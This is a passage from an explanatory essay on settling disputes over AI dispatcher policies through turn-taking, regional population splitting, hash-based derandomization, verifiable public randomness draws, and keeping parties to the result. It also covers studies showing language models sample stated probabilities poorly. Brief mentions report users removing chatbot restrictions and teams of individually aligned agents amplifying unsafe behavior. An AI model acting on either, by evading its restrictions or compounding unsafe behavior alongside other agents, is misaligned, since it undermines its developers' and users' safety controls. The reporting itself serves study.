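Turns would then vary in length, so the parties should count time instead of turns. If A takes two weeks on average to return to the chosen state and B takes one, B needs two turns for every turn of A to get equal time. Fudenberg and Maskin's rule of running the policy furthest below its target can also make up for delays, as long as the scheduler counts the time each policy has run.

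A fixed order limits how many kinds of handover need to be verified. Rotating through ten policies in the same order every time produces ten kinds, whereas a schedule that allows any order can produce 90.

### When cautious parties should prefer turns

Parties who refuse a lottery because of how they weigh probabilities may still accept a schedule of turns. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, the fair draw is worth 0.536 to each side, less than the 0.55 from policy C. Alternation involves no probabilities, so it is worth 0.6 to each side without discounting. At δ = 0.9, even the side that goes second gets 0.579. Cautious parties should prefer turns to a draw when handovers are safe and easy and good periods can make up for bad ones.

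The last condition fails if a single bad period can do lasting damage. Suppose a factory would go bankrupt after a full year under policy A. Annual turns would certainly bankrupt it, while a single draw would give it an even chance of survival. Monthly turns might solve the problem if the factory can live on its savings or stocks for a month. If it can't, policy C is safer than drawing lots or taking turns.

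The parties still have to decide who goes first, and they can toss a coin for it. With simple alternation and δ = 0.9, the winner of the toss gets 0.621 and the loser 0.579. A side that uses Tversky and Kahneman's weights values this toss at about 0.597, so it would accept a lottery over the order of turns even though it would refuse one over the policies.

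## Giving different users or regions different policies

Taking turns requires handovers, which can be costly, unsafe or impossible. If the AI system runs as many separate copies, the parties can use *population splitting* instead. They assign each policy to a fixed share of users, regions or devices, which keep that policy until the agreement ends.

Suppose the residents' body and the factory association are bargaining over a country with 100 equal regions. Each region has its own dispatcher and the same utilities as the district, (1, 0.2) for policy A and (0.2, 1) for policy B. If 50 regions run A and 50 run B, each side averages 0.6, the same as its expected value from a fair draw for the whole country. Neither side risks ending up with 0.2, so parties who dislike gambles may accept a split.

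Members of the same side still get unequal results. Residents of a B region get 0.2 for the whole run, while residents of an A region get 1. Under a single draw, all residents would get the same result. The split therefore moves part of the conflict inside each side, and the residents' body may have to compensate its members in B regions.

### When the shares add up

The calculation assumes that each party's utility for the whole country is the sum of its utilities from each region. The assumption fails for a manufacturer that needs parts from every region, because reliable power in half of them may be worth little more to it than reliable power in none. It also fails if the residents' body objects to inequality between regions.

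If utilities do add up and the population is very large, a split can match any lottery exactly, even if the units differ from one another. For two policies, the argument has four steps:

1. For any group S of units, let D(S) list how much each party gains or loses when the units in S run A instead of B.
2. These gains and losses add up over separate groups. If every unit is too small to matter by itself, *Lyapunov's convexity theorem* shows that the possible values of D(S) form a convex set.
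3. That set contains zero, for the empty group, and D(all), for the whole population. It therefore also contains p × D(all) for any p between 0 and 1.
4. Some group S has exactly this value. Running A in S and B elsewhere gives every party what it would expect from a lottery that picks A with probability p.

When units differ, a split can even beat every lottery over A and B, because the parties can choose which units run which policy. Suppose half the regions are mostly residential and half are mostly industrial:

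| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Residential region | (1.5, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.5) |
| Industrial region | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.1, 1.5) |

Averaged across the country, A still gives (1, 0.2) and B gives (0.2, 1). Running A in the residential regions and B in the industrial ones gives each side 0.8, compared with 0.6 from the fair draw.

When there are few users or regions, the parties may have to round their target shares. With n equal regions, they can get within 1/(2n) of any target share, so a side loses at most 0.4/n in the original example, or 0.004 for 100 regions. With three regions, the result is as uneven as it was with three one-year turns.

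If the regions are unequal, a related result called the Shapley–Folkman lemma shows that two parties can match a lottery exactly by holding separate draws in at most two regions and fixing the policy in all the others. This is true however many regions there are.

Dividing policies by region is harder when one region dominates. If the capital accounts for 60 percent of both sides' utility, running A there and B elsewhere is worth 0.68 to the residents and 0.52 to the factories, so the factories would prefer policy C, which gives them 0.55.

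### Replacing coin tosses with hashing

Machine-learning engineers face a similar problem with classifiers that answer yes or no at random. Training under constraints often produces a lottery over several classifiers, just as constrained reinforcement learning produces a mixture of policies. Random answers are hard to debug and easy to exploit. If a spam filter blocks each copy of a message with an independent 99 percent chance, a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect some to get through.

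*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) studies how to remove a classifier's randomness while keeping its average behavior. Let f(x) be the probability that the original classifier answers yes to case x. *Thresholding*, the usual method, answers yes whenever f(x) is above one half. But if f(x) is 0.51 for every case, the new classifier always answers yes, whereas the original answered no 49 percent of the time.

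Their alternative uses a *hash function*, which converts a case's data into a number h from 1 to k. The number looks random but is always the same for the same data. The classifier answers yes if

f(x) ≥ (2h − 1) / (2k)

With k = 10, the possible thresholds run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. A case with f(x) = 0.3 gets a yes if h is 1, 2 or 3, so about 30 percent of such cases do, and each case gets the same answer every time. An AI company could similarly hash account numbers to give a policy to a chosen share of its users.

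Cotter and colleagues prove that the averages stay close to the original ones if the engineers pick the hash function at random from a family that gives any two different cases unrelated numbers. For N equally common cases and a large k, their bound implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, m chosen averages, such as error rates in different groups, all change by less than about

½ × √(m / (δN))

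For one average and δ = 0.05, this is 0.2 percentage points with a million cases but 22 points with 100 cases. Hashing therefore works for millions of users, but 100 regions need a fixed quota.

They also prove that with any deterministic method, if a single case x makes up a fraction q of the data, some average must change by at least q times the smaller of f(x) and 1 − f(x). The capital raises the same problem, since one large unit cannot be half A and half B.

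Lotteries over a few classifiers can use a variant called *variable binning*. It sorts cases into groups of similar ones and divides each group into bins whose sizes match the lottery's probabilities. Each classifier then handles one bin in each group, so this is a form of population splitting.

They tested the methods on six datasets, including predictions of reoffending and of bar exam results. One task was to classify cases with similar accuracy for a protected group and for everyone. The other was to predict numbers so that the predictions had similar distributions for the protected group and for everyone. In this second task, the simple alternative was to average the models' predictions. The table gives the largest change from the original lottery on test data across the six datasets.

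| Method | Classification: sum of four true positive rates | Classification: fairness gap | Prediction: squared error | Prediction: fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding or averaging | 0.099 | 0.11 | 0.262 | 0.09 |
| Hashing | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.013 | 0.07 |
| Variable binning | 0.013 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Hashing barely affected accuracy, but it changed fairness gaps by 0.03 or 0.07, which is large given that training aimed to keep each gap within 0.01. Parties who replace a lottery with a split should remeasure every average they care about.

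### Similar cases with different results

Hashing can give two almost identical cases different answers, even if the original classifier gave them almost the same probability of a yes. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that this problem can be nearly as bad as possible. They construct sets of very similar cases in which any two get different answers about half the time, as if the classifier had tossed a separate coin for each.

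The opposite approach is to draw one threshold r for everyone and answer yes whenever f(x) is at least r. Two cases then get different answers only if r falls between their probabilities, so similar cases usually get the same answer. But the overall share of yes answers depends heavily on one draw. Parties likewise choose between a single draw for the whole country, which treats all regions alike, and separate assignments, which keep the averages steady.

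Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that sorts cases into groups, so that similar cases are likely to land together, and then hashes the groups. In one of their examples, there is at least a 75 percent chance that at least 76 percent of close pairs get the same answer. The parties could similarly assign policies to whole neighborhoods instead of individual homes, but some neighbors on opposite sides of a border would still have different policies.

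Whether that is unfair depends partly on how the parties drew the border. Cotter and colleagues note that people often consider a lottery fair if they think its mechanism is fair, whatever their own result. A resident who gets the worse policy may accept a public draw between two maps more readily than a map that officials chose.

### Language models for different groups

Developers have practical reasons to offer more than one version of a language model. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that a standard training method can favor the most common preferences and serve other users worse. It proposes judging each reward against the past rewards of users with similar preferences. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that people prefer models other than the overall favorite for some combinations of language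 and task.

Training a separate model for every user would be expensive. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for a small set of models that serves everyone almost as well. They describe a user's preferences by weights on d objectives, such as helpfulness and conciseness. Their algorithm, PALM, lays a grid over the possible weights and trains a new model only where the existing ones might not be good enough. It then removes redundant models. Given ideal training, the set contains a nearly optimal model for every choice of weights and has at most

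d × (2 + (6/μ) × log(1/α))^(d − 1)

models, where smaller values of μ and α mean stricter tolerances. The bound is loose. For two objectives, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows more than 550 models, although each user might still lose 20 percent of the best possible score, plus a further allowance. Kim and colleagues report that PALM's sets generally came closer to the best score than sets of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights.

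If people care only about their own assistant, a menu like this may remove the need for a bargain, because each person can choose the version they like. It does not settle the dispute over electricity, because the residents' choice of policy A also cuts the factories' supply.

Governments may also want different versions of an AI model for different countries. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot of a localized ChatGPT for students in Estonia. Some rules, including a ban on enabling mass surveillance, apply to every version. Localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts.

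A less harmless example is the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI is working on for the government of the United Arab Emirates, as reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). One person who worked on the project told Albergotti that the country hopes the chatbot will follow the monarchy's political line, which would be hard to reconcile with a minimum standard that bans changing the balance of facts.

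*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that developers need a single policy for all users if they cannot tell which type of user they are serving, and may prefer one if a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes.

### One large draw or many small shares

A fair draw and an even split have the same averages but spread risk differently. Suppose there are 100 regions, policy A is harmless, and each region that runs policy B has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure. Under a single fair draw, either all the regions run A or all run B, while under an even split, 50 regions always run B.

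| | Single fair draw | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one failure | ½ × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 31.7% | 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% |
| Chance of at least three failures | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The single draw is better if one failure anywhere would be fatal, for example because a local blackout would bring down the national grid. It concentrates failures in different regions in the same outcome, where a second failure does no further harm because the first was already fatal.

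If only the total number of failures matters, and each failure adds the same amount of harm, the two designs are equally good on average. A country that can repair two regions at a time but not three should prefer the split, because it makes three or more failures at once about a third as likely.

These numbers change if failures have a common cause. Suppose instead that policy B has a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes it fail wherever it runs. The single draw then has a 0.5 percent chance of failure in all 100 regions, while the split has a 1 percent chance of failure in 50. The expected number of failed regions is still 0.5 under both. The split makes failure twice as likely but always leaves half the country working, which may be enough reason to choose it if those regions can help the others recover.

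The parties may also care how evenly risk falls on individuals. Keeney (1980) proves in *Equity and Public Risk* that anyone who judges outcomes by the number of deaths and wants individual risks balanced fairly must be willing to gamble on that number. He also shows that this preference conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. By this reasoning, people who care most about equal risks would lean towards the single draw, and people who fear large disasters would lean towards the split.

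A later note in the same journal, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain loss of one unidentified life among N people with an independent 1/N risk of death for each of them. Its results suggest that most people are averse to catastrophes and so prefer the certain loss. This gives some support to the split, although choosing between those prospects is quite different from choosing a policy for a power network.

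### Moving to a better policy

A split gives people a reason to change which policy applies to them. If a fifth of the factory capacity in A regions moved to B regions, 60 percent of all capacity would have priority. The factories would average 0.68 before moving costs, and homes in B regions would face more competition for electricity. Some movement may be useful because people who care most about a policy can move to where it applies. But movement also changes the bargain the parties agreed to.

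*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) explains that a deterministic rule cannot distinguish between features that people can change freely, whereas a randomized rule can. If the dispatcher relied on the address a company reported, every factory could report one in a B region without moving. The parties could instead use the physical location of the electricity meter, or record everyone's location before drawing the map at random, so that nobody knows in advance which address to claim.

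Hashing is also vulnerable to manipulation. As Cotter and colleagues point out, a spammer can change a few spaces in a message to get a new hash number, and a user could open new accounts until one gets the policy she wants. Grouping similar messages makes this harder but makes the averages less accurate.

Copies of an AI model are even harder to confine to one region. Albergotti notes that users can sometimes remove a model's restrictions, and people in countries with strict censorship may switch to open models that run on their own devices. Different regional policies are therefore easier to enforce on dispatchers attached to physical power lines than on chatbots.

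### Policies that collide

Two policies can each be safe alone but dangerous together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of traffic. People can drive safely if they all keep left or all keep right, but the two conventions are incompatible on the same road.

Dispatchers could have a similar conflict. Suppose a power line connects a northern and a southern region. When the line overloads, policy A makes the northern region reduce the flow, and policy B makes the southern region do it. Either policy works if both regions run it. If the north runs B and the south runs A, neither region reduces the flow and the line may fail. If the north runs A and the south runs B, both regions reduce the flow and it may drop too far.

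The danger remains even if each region's rewards depend only on its own actions. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) proves that, for any number of agents above one, there is a cooperative task with such rewards in which agents that choose separately from a library of joint policies do worse than if they had all followed any one of those policies. Each agent estimates the value of its action assuming the others will follow the library policy. But the others also make new choices, so the group ends up in a situation that none of the estimates covered.

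Recent experiments with language models also show why testing each copy alone is not enough. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) built teams from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and gave each copy instructions for a different role. It found that combining individually aligned agents could amplify unsafe behavior. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent could worsen results for the group, and warns that such agents may represent users with competing goals. Neither experiment tested a negotiated split between verified policies.

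### Verifying a mixed population

If a single draw sets the policy for the whole country, engineers have to verify the country with A everywhere and with B everywhere. If regions cannot affect one another, a proof for one region under A and a proof for one region under B also cover every way of dividing the regions between the two policies. If regions can affect one another, the engineers also have to verify the mixed population.

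There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 regions out of 100, so checking the possible splits one by one is impractical. The parties could agree on one map before verification starts, but any later change to the map might require a new proof.

A more flexible approach is to agree on rules for the connections between regions. The engineers would prove the following for each policy:

If every neighbor has kept its power flows within the agreed limits so far, this region is safe and will keep its own flows within the limits at the next step.

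If every region starts within the limits, none can be the first to break them, so all stay safe under any map. The rules would also have to settle conflicts between conventions, for instance by always making the northern region respond to an overload.

The national average can meet a safety limit that some regions break, just as a lottery's average can meet a limit that some of its outcomes break. The safety standard must therefore state whether its limit applies to each region or to the whole country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern for language models, warning that pooled averages can hide failures in particular groups, so developers who treat groups differently should report test results for each one.

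Running policies side by side can also reveal mistakes in the proofs. If B's true chance of failure were 5 percent per region instead of 1 percent, there would be a 92 percent chance of at least one failure across 50 regions, although a single failure would not prove the estimate wrong. The parties could then replace B with A one region at a time. Proofs that cover every map would also cover each stage of the replacement, but the engineers would still have to prove the handover within each region was safe.

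## Carrying out the draw and keeping to its result

Once the residents' body and the factory association have agreed on a lottery, they need a random event that both trust. After the draw, one side has to accept the policy it likes less.

### The procedure

1. Put the components and their probabilities in writing. For each policy, the parties record a *cryptographic hash* of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
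2. Choose a source of randomness that no party controls, and name the exact future output to use.
3. Publish the rule that turns this output into a policy. For the lottery with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, a random number from 1 to 8 could select A for 1 to 3, B for 4 to 6, and C for 7 or 8.
4. Make the draw, and let each side work out the result for itself.
5. Confirm that the selected policy is the one running.

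The first three steps must be complete before anyone can know the output. If the factories could see ten fair outputs and then choose which one counted, they would have a 99.9 percent chance, 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, of finding at least one in their favor.

The last step needs separate evidence that the district is running the chosen policy, because the random number shows only which policy it should run. Engineers from both sides can compare the hash of the installed software with the one on the list. They should also replay a few recorded shortages on the installed system, since A and B may behave identically until supply runs short.

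### Adding two secret numbers

Two parties can make the draw themselves if they trust nobody else to do it. Each picks a secret number from 0 to 99. They then add the numbers and keep the last two digits. A result from 0 to 49 selects policy A, and a result from 50 to 99 selects policy B. If the residents pick 37 and the factories pick 85, the sum is 122 and the result is 22, so the district runs policy A.

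If either the residents or the factories pick their number at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other side picks, so one honest side is enough to make the draw random. But this works only if neither side learns the other's number before choosing its own. A side that did could pick a number that makes it win.

*Commit-and-reveal* solves this. Each side publishes a hash of its number and reveals the number only once both hashes are public. Neither side can then change its number, because the new one wouldn't match the published hash. Each side must add a long random string to its number before hashing, because otherwise the other side could hash all 100 possible numbers and find the match. Each side should also include its own name in what it hashes. Otherwise the factories could submit a copy of the residents' hash and later repeat whatever the residents reveal. The two numbers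 would then be the same and their sum always even, which would decide the draw under a rule that assigned even sums to B.

The side that reveals last still has an advantage, because it knows the result before the other side does. If the factories could force one new draw by refusing to reveal after a loss, their chance of winning would rise from 1/2 to 3/4. The agreement can prevent this by counting a missed deadline as a loss. Another remedy is to split each number into shares held by several people, so that a large enough group of them can reconstruct it. Oasis' *Random Beacon* documents a working system of this kind for a computer network and states that its randomness is secure as long as enough participants take part and at least one is honest.

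### Public sources of randomness

A *randomness beacon* publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals for anyone to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a prototype since 2013. The current version, described in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST numbers, time-stamps and signs each value, and includes a hash of the previous one, so it cannot change an old value without breaking the chain of hashes. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019) published the format as a draft in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, and NIST was still developing it in January 2025.

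The district could agree to use the first value after noon on 1 March. It would read the 512 bits as a whole number R and run policy A if

R < p × 2⁵¹²

where p is the agreed probability of A. The agreement also has to name a substitute in case no value appears. Quantum Computing Report writes that CURBy, a beacon based on quantum measurements, produced verifiable randomness in 99.7 percent of attempts in its first 40 days, so even a good beacon sometimes fails.

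The chain of hashes protects past values but does not stop a dishonest operator from choosing the next one. Verdict, a technology magazine, warns that a beacon with a single source is open to abuse and cites the Hot Lotto scandal, in which the information security director of an American lottery association rigged draws.

The drand network spreads this power among organizations that include Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and University College London. Each member holds a share of a secret key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign each round. Each round has only one valid signature, so the members cannot choose among several. A group smaller than the minimum cannot calculate the signature early. Anyone can check the signature and derive the random number from it.

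The parties can also combine a beacon with their own secret numbers. They commit to their numbers, wait for the beacon's value, then reveal their numbers and add them to the beacon's value. A dishonest beacon operator working with the factories could not control the sum, because it would not know the residents' number before publishing the beacon's value.

A *verifiable random function* is useful when there are many draws. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues describe it in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* as a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. A company that splits its users between policies could apply such a function to account numbers. Users could then verify their assignments but could not work out in advance which new account would get the policy they wanted. The key holder can calculate every result in advance, though,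 so the parties must fix the key before the inputs.

### Why the AI system should not make the draw

If the dispatcher contains a language model, telling the model to pick A with a certain probability may be simple, but it is unreliable. Language models are very poor at following stated odds, even though they generate text by random sampling.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate requests. All eight models tested nearly always gave whichever answer was supposed to be more likely. Setting Gemini's *temperature*, which controls how varied its outputs are, to the maximum had essentially no effect.

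Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same with GPT-4o. When asked for a 70/30 split between two answers, the model gave the first answer all 200 times. When asked to flip a fair coin, it answered heads 85 percent of the time, and when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of cases. When they ruled out 42, its most common answer became 37. Yet the model could write down the requested distribution almost perfectly in a single answer. In one family of models, sampling became less accurate at each stage of instruction-following training, so better training of the usual kind may not solve the problem.

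*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate requests each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test for every distribution.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) reports the most recent measurements. Foster gave six models nine target probabilities between 1 and 99 percent. The models reasoned before answering, with or without access to a tool that returned a random number. The table shows the average difference between the requested and actual frequencies, in percentage points.

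| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Expected from perfect draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

These averages understate the problem for a bargain, because a model that never picks an option with a 1 percent chance is off by only one percentage point. When the old manual dispatch is worth 0.3 to the factories, the Nash lottery gives policy A a 31 percent chance. A model that always picks the likelier option would leave the residents no chance of A.

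An even draw is no safer, because whoever wrote the prompt could tilt it without changing the stated probabilities. When Foster asked for equal odds, Gemini picked the option named in the instruction 35 percent of the time if it was listed first and 67 percent if it was listed second.

The tool largely removes these errors, but a model may not use it. In a game where the best strategy was to randomize, Gemma 4 called the tool in 98 percent of decisions when the prizes were balanced and in only 7 percent when one prize was larger. The district avoids this problem by making the draw outside the AI system and installing the selected policy. Both sides can then check the draw, which they could not do if it took place inside the model.

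### Checking one draw and checking many

A single result is almost no evidence of whether a draw was fair. If the district draws A, the probability of A could have been 50, 90 or 100 percent. The parties can only check the procedure, by comparing the dates of the documents, verifying the beacon's signature and repeating the calculation.

With many draws, an auditor can also compare the frequencies with the agreed probabilities. To detect a coin that selects A 45 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, she needs about

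((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780 draws

This gives her a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a fair coin is biased and an 80 percent chance of detecting the biased one. She needs about 190 draws for a coin that selects A 40 percent of the time, and about 19,600 for one that selects it 49 percent of the time. Foster's experiment used 1,440 answers per condition, because it allowed for six comparisons, to get an 88 percent chance of detecting a five-point departure.

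A district that draws once a year would need 780 years to collect 780 results, but a regulator could collect them in a single round from 780 districts that used the same device. The bias matters long before anyone can detect it, since a coin at 45 percent lowers the residents' expected utility from 0.6 to 0.56, barely above the 0.55 they would get from policy C.

A model's choices can have the right frequencies and still be predictable. When Foster showed models their own earlier choices and asked for equal odds, Gemma 4 chose each option exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. Fair draws would do so in about 12 of 48. An auditor who only counted the totals would find nothing wrong, but anyone who had seen the first nine choices could predict the tenth. Auditors should also count how often consecutive results differ, which for a fair coin is about half the time.

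Public randomness makes most of this statistical work unnecessary. If the parties keep the beacon's values and the rule, they can recalculate every result, and a single mismatch reveals a fault.

### Why a fair draw may not settle the matter

Two countries that would otherwise go to war both do better with a draw that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, therefore concludes that such countries fight because they cannot commit to an agreement, not because there is no agreement both would accept.

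In the earlier example of a war over territory, the first country expects 0.3 from fighting. If it loses the draw, accepting the result gives it nothing, so it still has a reason to fight. Powell makes a similar point about arbitration, which is of little use if the loser can go to court afterwards.

In the district, if the draw selects A, the factories get 0.2 but would get an expected 0.6 from another fair draw, so they may demand one. Machina has a well-known example of such a demand. A mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, because she prefers the toss to giving it to either child outright. Her son loses and points out that, by her own ranking, she should toss again. She replies that he has had his chance.

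Her refusal is consistent because she still takes into account the chance her son had, as in Epstein and Segal's account of a society that remembers its draws. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends such preferences on related grounds, arguing that critics cannot show the resulting choices to be irrational if people value the gamble itself and not only its possible outcomes.

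An arbitrator can consistently refuse a second draw, whether or not she thinks a fair draw is morally better than its results. But the losing side can keep asking for one without being inconsistent, because the factories wanted the best deal for themselves before the draw and still want it afterwards. The parties therefore need something other than consistency to hold them to the result.

The winner may also try to gain more than it won. The residents could present a change in their favor as a routine software update, or use their position under policy A to demand better terms when the agreement expires. Powell shows that the mere expectation of such a shift can prevent an agreement. For patient states, the one that is about to become weaker prefers to fight now if

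Δ × (1 − d) > d

where d is the fraction of the disputed value that war destroys, and Δ is the expected rise in its opponent's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. By the same reasoning, a side may refuse a fair draw if losing would also leave it much weaker in the next negotiation.

### What renegotiation does to the lottery's value

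Suppose both sides know that the loser can force a return to policy C with probability r. Each then expects 0.6 − 0.05r from the fair draw. If the loser always succeeds, each expects 0.55, which they could have had by adopting C without a draw.

Repeated draws can be worse than that. If every result leads to another draw with probability r, and each extra draw costs each side c in delay and legal fees, the lottery is worth

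0.6 − c × r / (1 − r)

With r = 1/2 and c = 0.05, the whole advantage over C disappears. If either value is higher, the parties would do better with C from the start.

If only one side can reopen the result, the damage falls unevenly on the two sides. If the residents can obtain one new draw after losing the first, the chance of A rises to 3/4. The lottery is then worth 0.8 to the residents and 0.4 to the factories, so the factories should refuse it.

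A party that can leave after the draw causes a similar problem. When manual dispatch is worth 0.3 to the factories, the Nash lottery has an expected value of 0.45 for the residents and 0.75 for the factories. If the factories return to manual dispatch whenever they lose the draw, their expected value rises to 0.78 and the residents' falls to 0.14.

Changes that need both sides' consent do not threaten the lottery in this way. Policy A is Pareto-optimal among the available options, so after a draw for A, the residents would agree to a different policy only in return for compensation. If engineers later found a policy worth (1, 0.4), the factories would gain and the residents would have no reason to object, so the agreement should allow changes that both sides accept.

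### Making the result hold

The most direct safeguard is to prevent either side from changing the policy alone. An independent operator can run the dispatcher and accept new software only if both sides have digitally signed it. This also blocks updates that quietly favor the winner, but the agreement then needs a way to install urgent repairs. An outside engineer could approve repairs that do not change who gets priority in a shortage.

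Each side can also pay a deposit that it forfeits if it tries to overturn the result. The factories would gain 0.4 from a new fair draw after losing, so if they think an attempt has a 25 percent chance of success, a deposit worth more than 0.1 to them removes their incentive to try. A deposit of the same size would keep them from leaving for manual dispatch. A floor that excludes every policy worth less to a party than no agreement also keeps parties from leaving, without requiring a deposit, but it may change how they share the gains.

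A shorter term gives the loser a reason to stay. Suppose the district repeats the Nash lottery every year, the factories' discount factor is 0.9, and leaving is permanent. After losing a draw, the factories value the agreement at 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.695, compared with 0.3 from manual dispatch. But the winner may try to prevent the next draw, much as a party in a rotation may refuse to hand over control, so an independent operator is still useful.

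Finally, the parties should agree beforehand on what can void a draw. They must raise any objections to the policies or the odds before the random number is generated. After that, only a procedural fault should void the draw. There should be a short deadline for claiming one, and an outsider should judge the claim, since the loser has a reason to look for faults and the winner to deny them. The agreement also needs a rule for what happens if a new discovery invalidates the selected policy's safety proof. The district must then stop running that policy despite the draw, but the losing side should not decide whether the proof has failed.

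### Signs that a draw has gone wrong

| Sign | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| The list of policies, the odds or the rule has a later date than the random number | Someone fitted the terms to a known result |
| The organizers changed the source or the time shortly before the draw, or ran unannounced "test" draws | Someone chose among several results |
| A revealed number does not match its hash, or a party reveals nothing | A party tried to change or cancel a losing result |
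| Two people apply the published rule to the same number and get different policies | The rule is ambiguous, or someone misapplied it |
| The running software has a different hash from the selected policy | Someone installed the wrong policy or changed it later |
| Homes wait in a shortage although the draw selected A | The installed policy is wrong, or a safety filter is overriding it |
| Over many draws, the frequencies are off or the results alternate too regularly | The source is biased or predictable |
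| The winner proposes an update that affects priorities soon after the draw | The winner may be trying to extend its gain |
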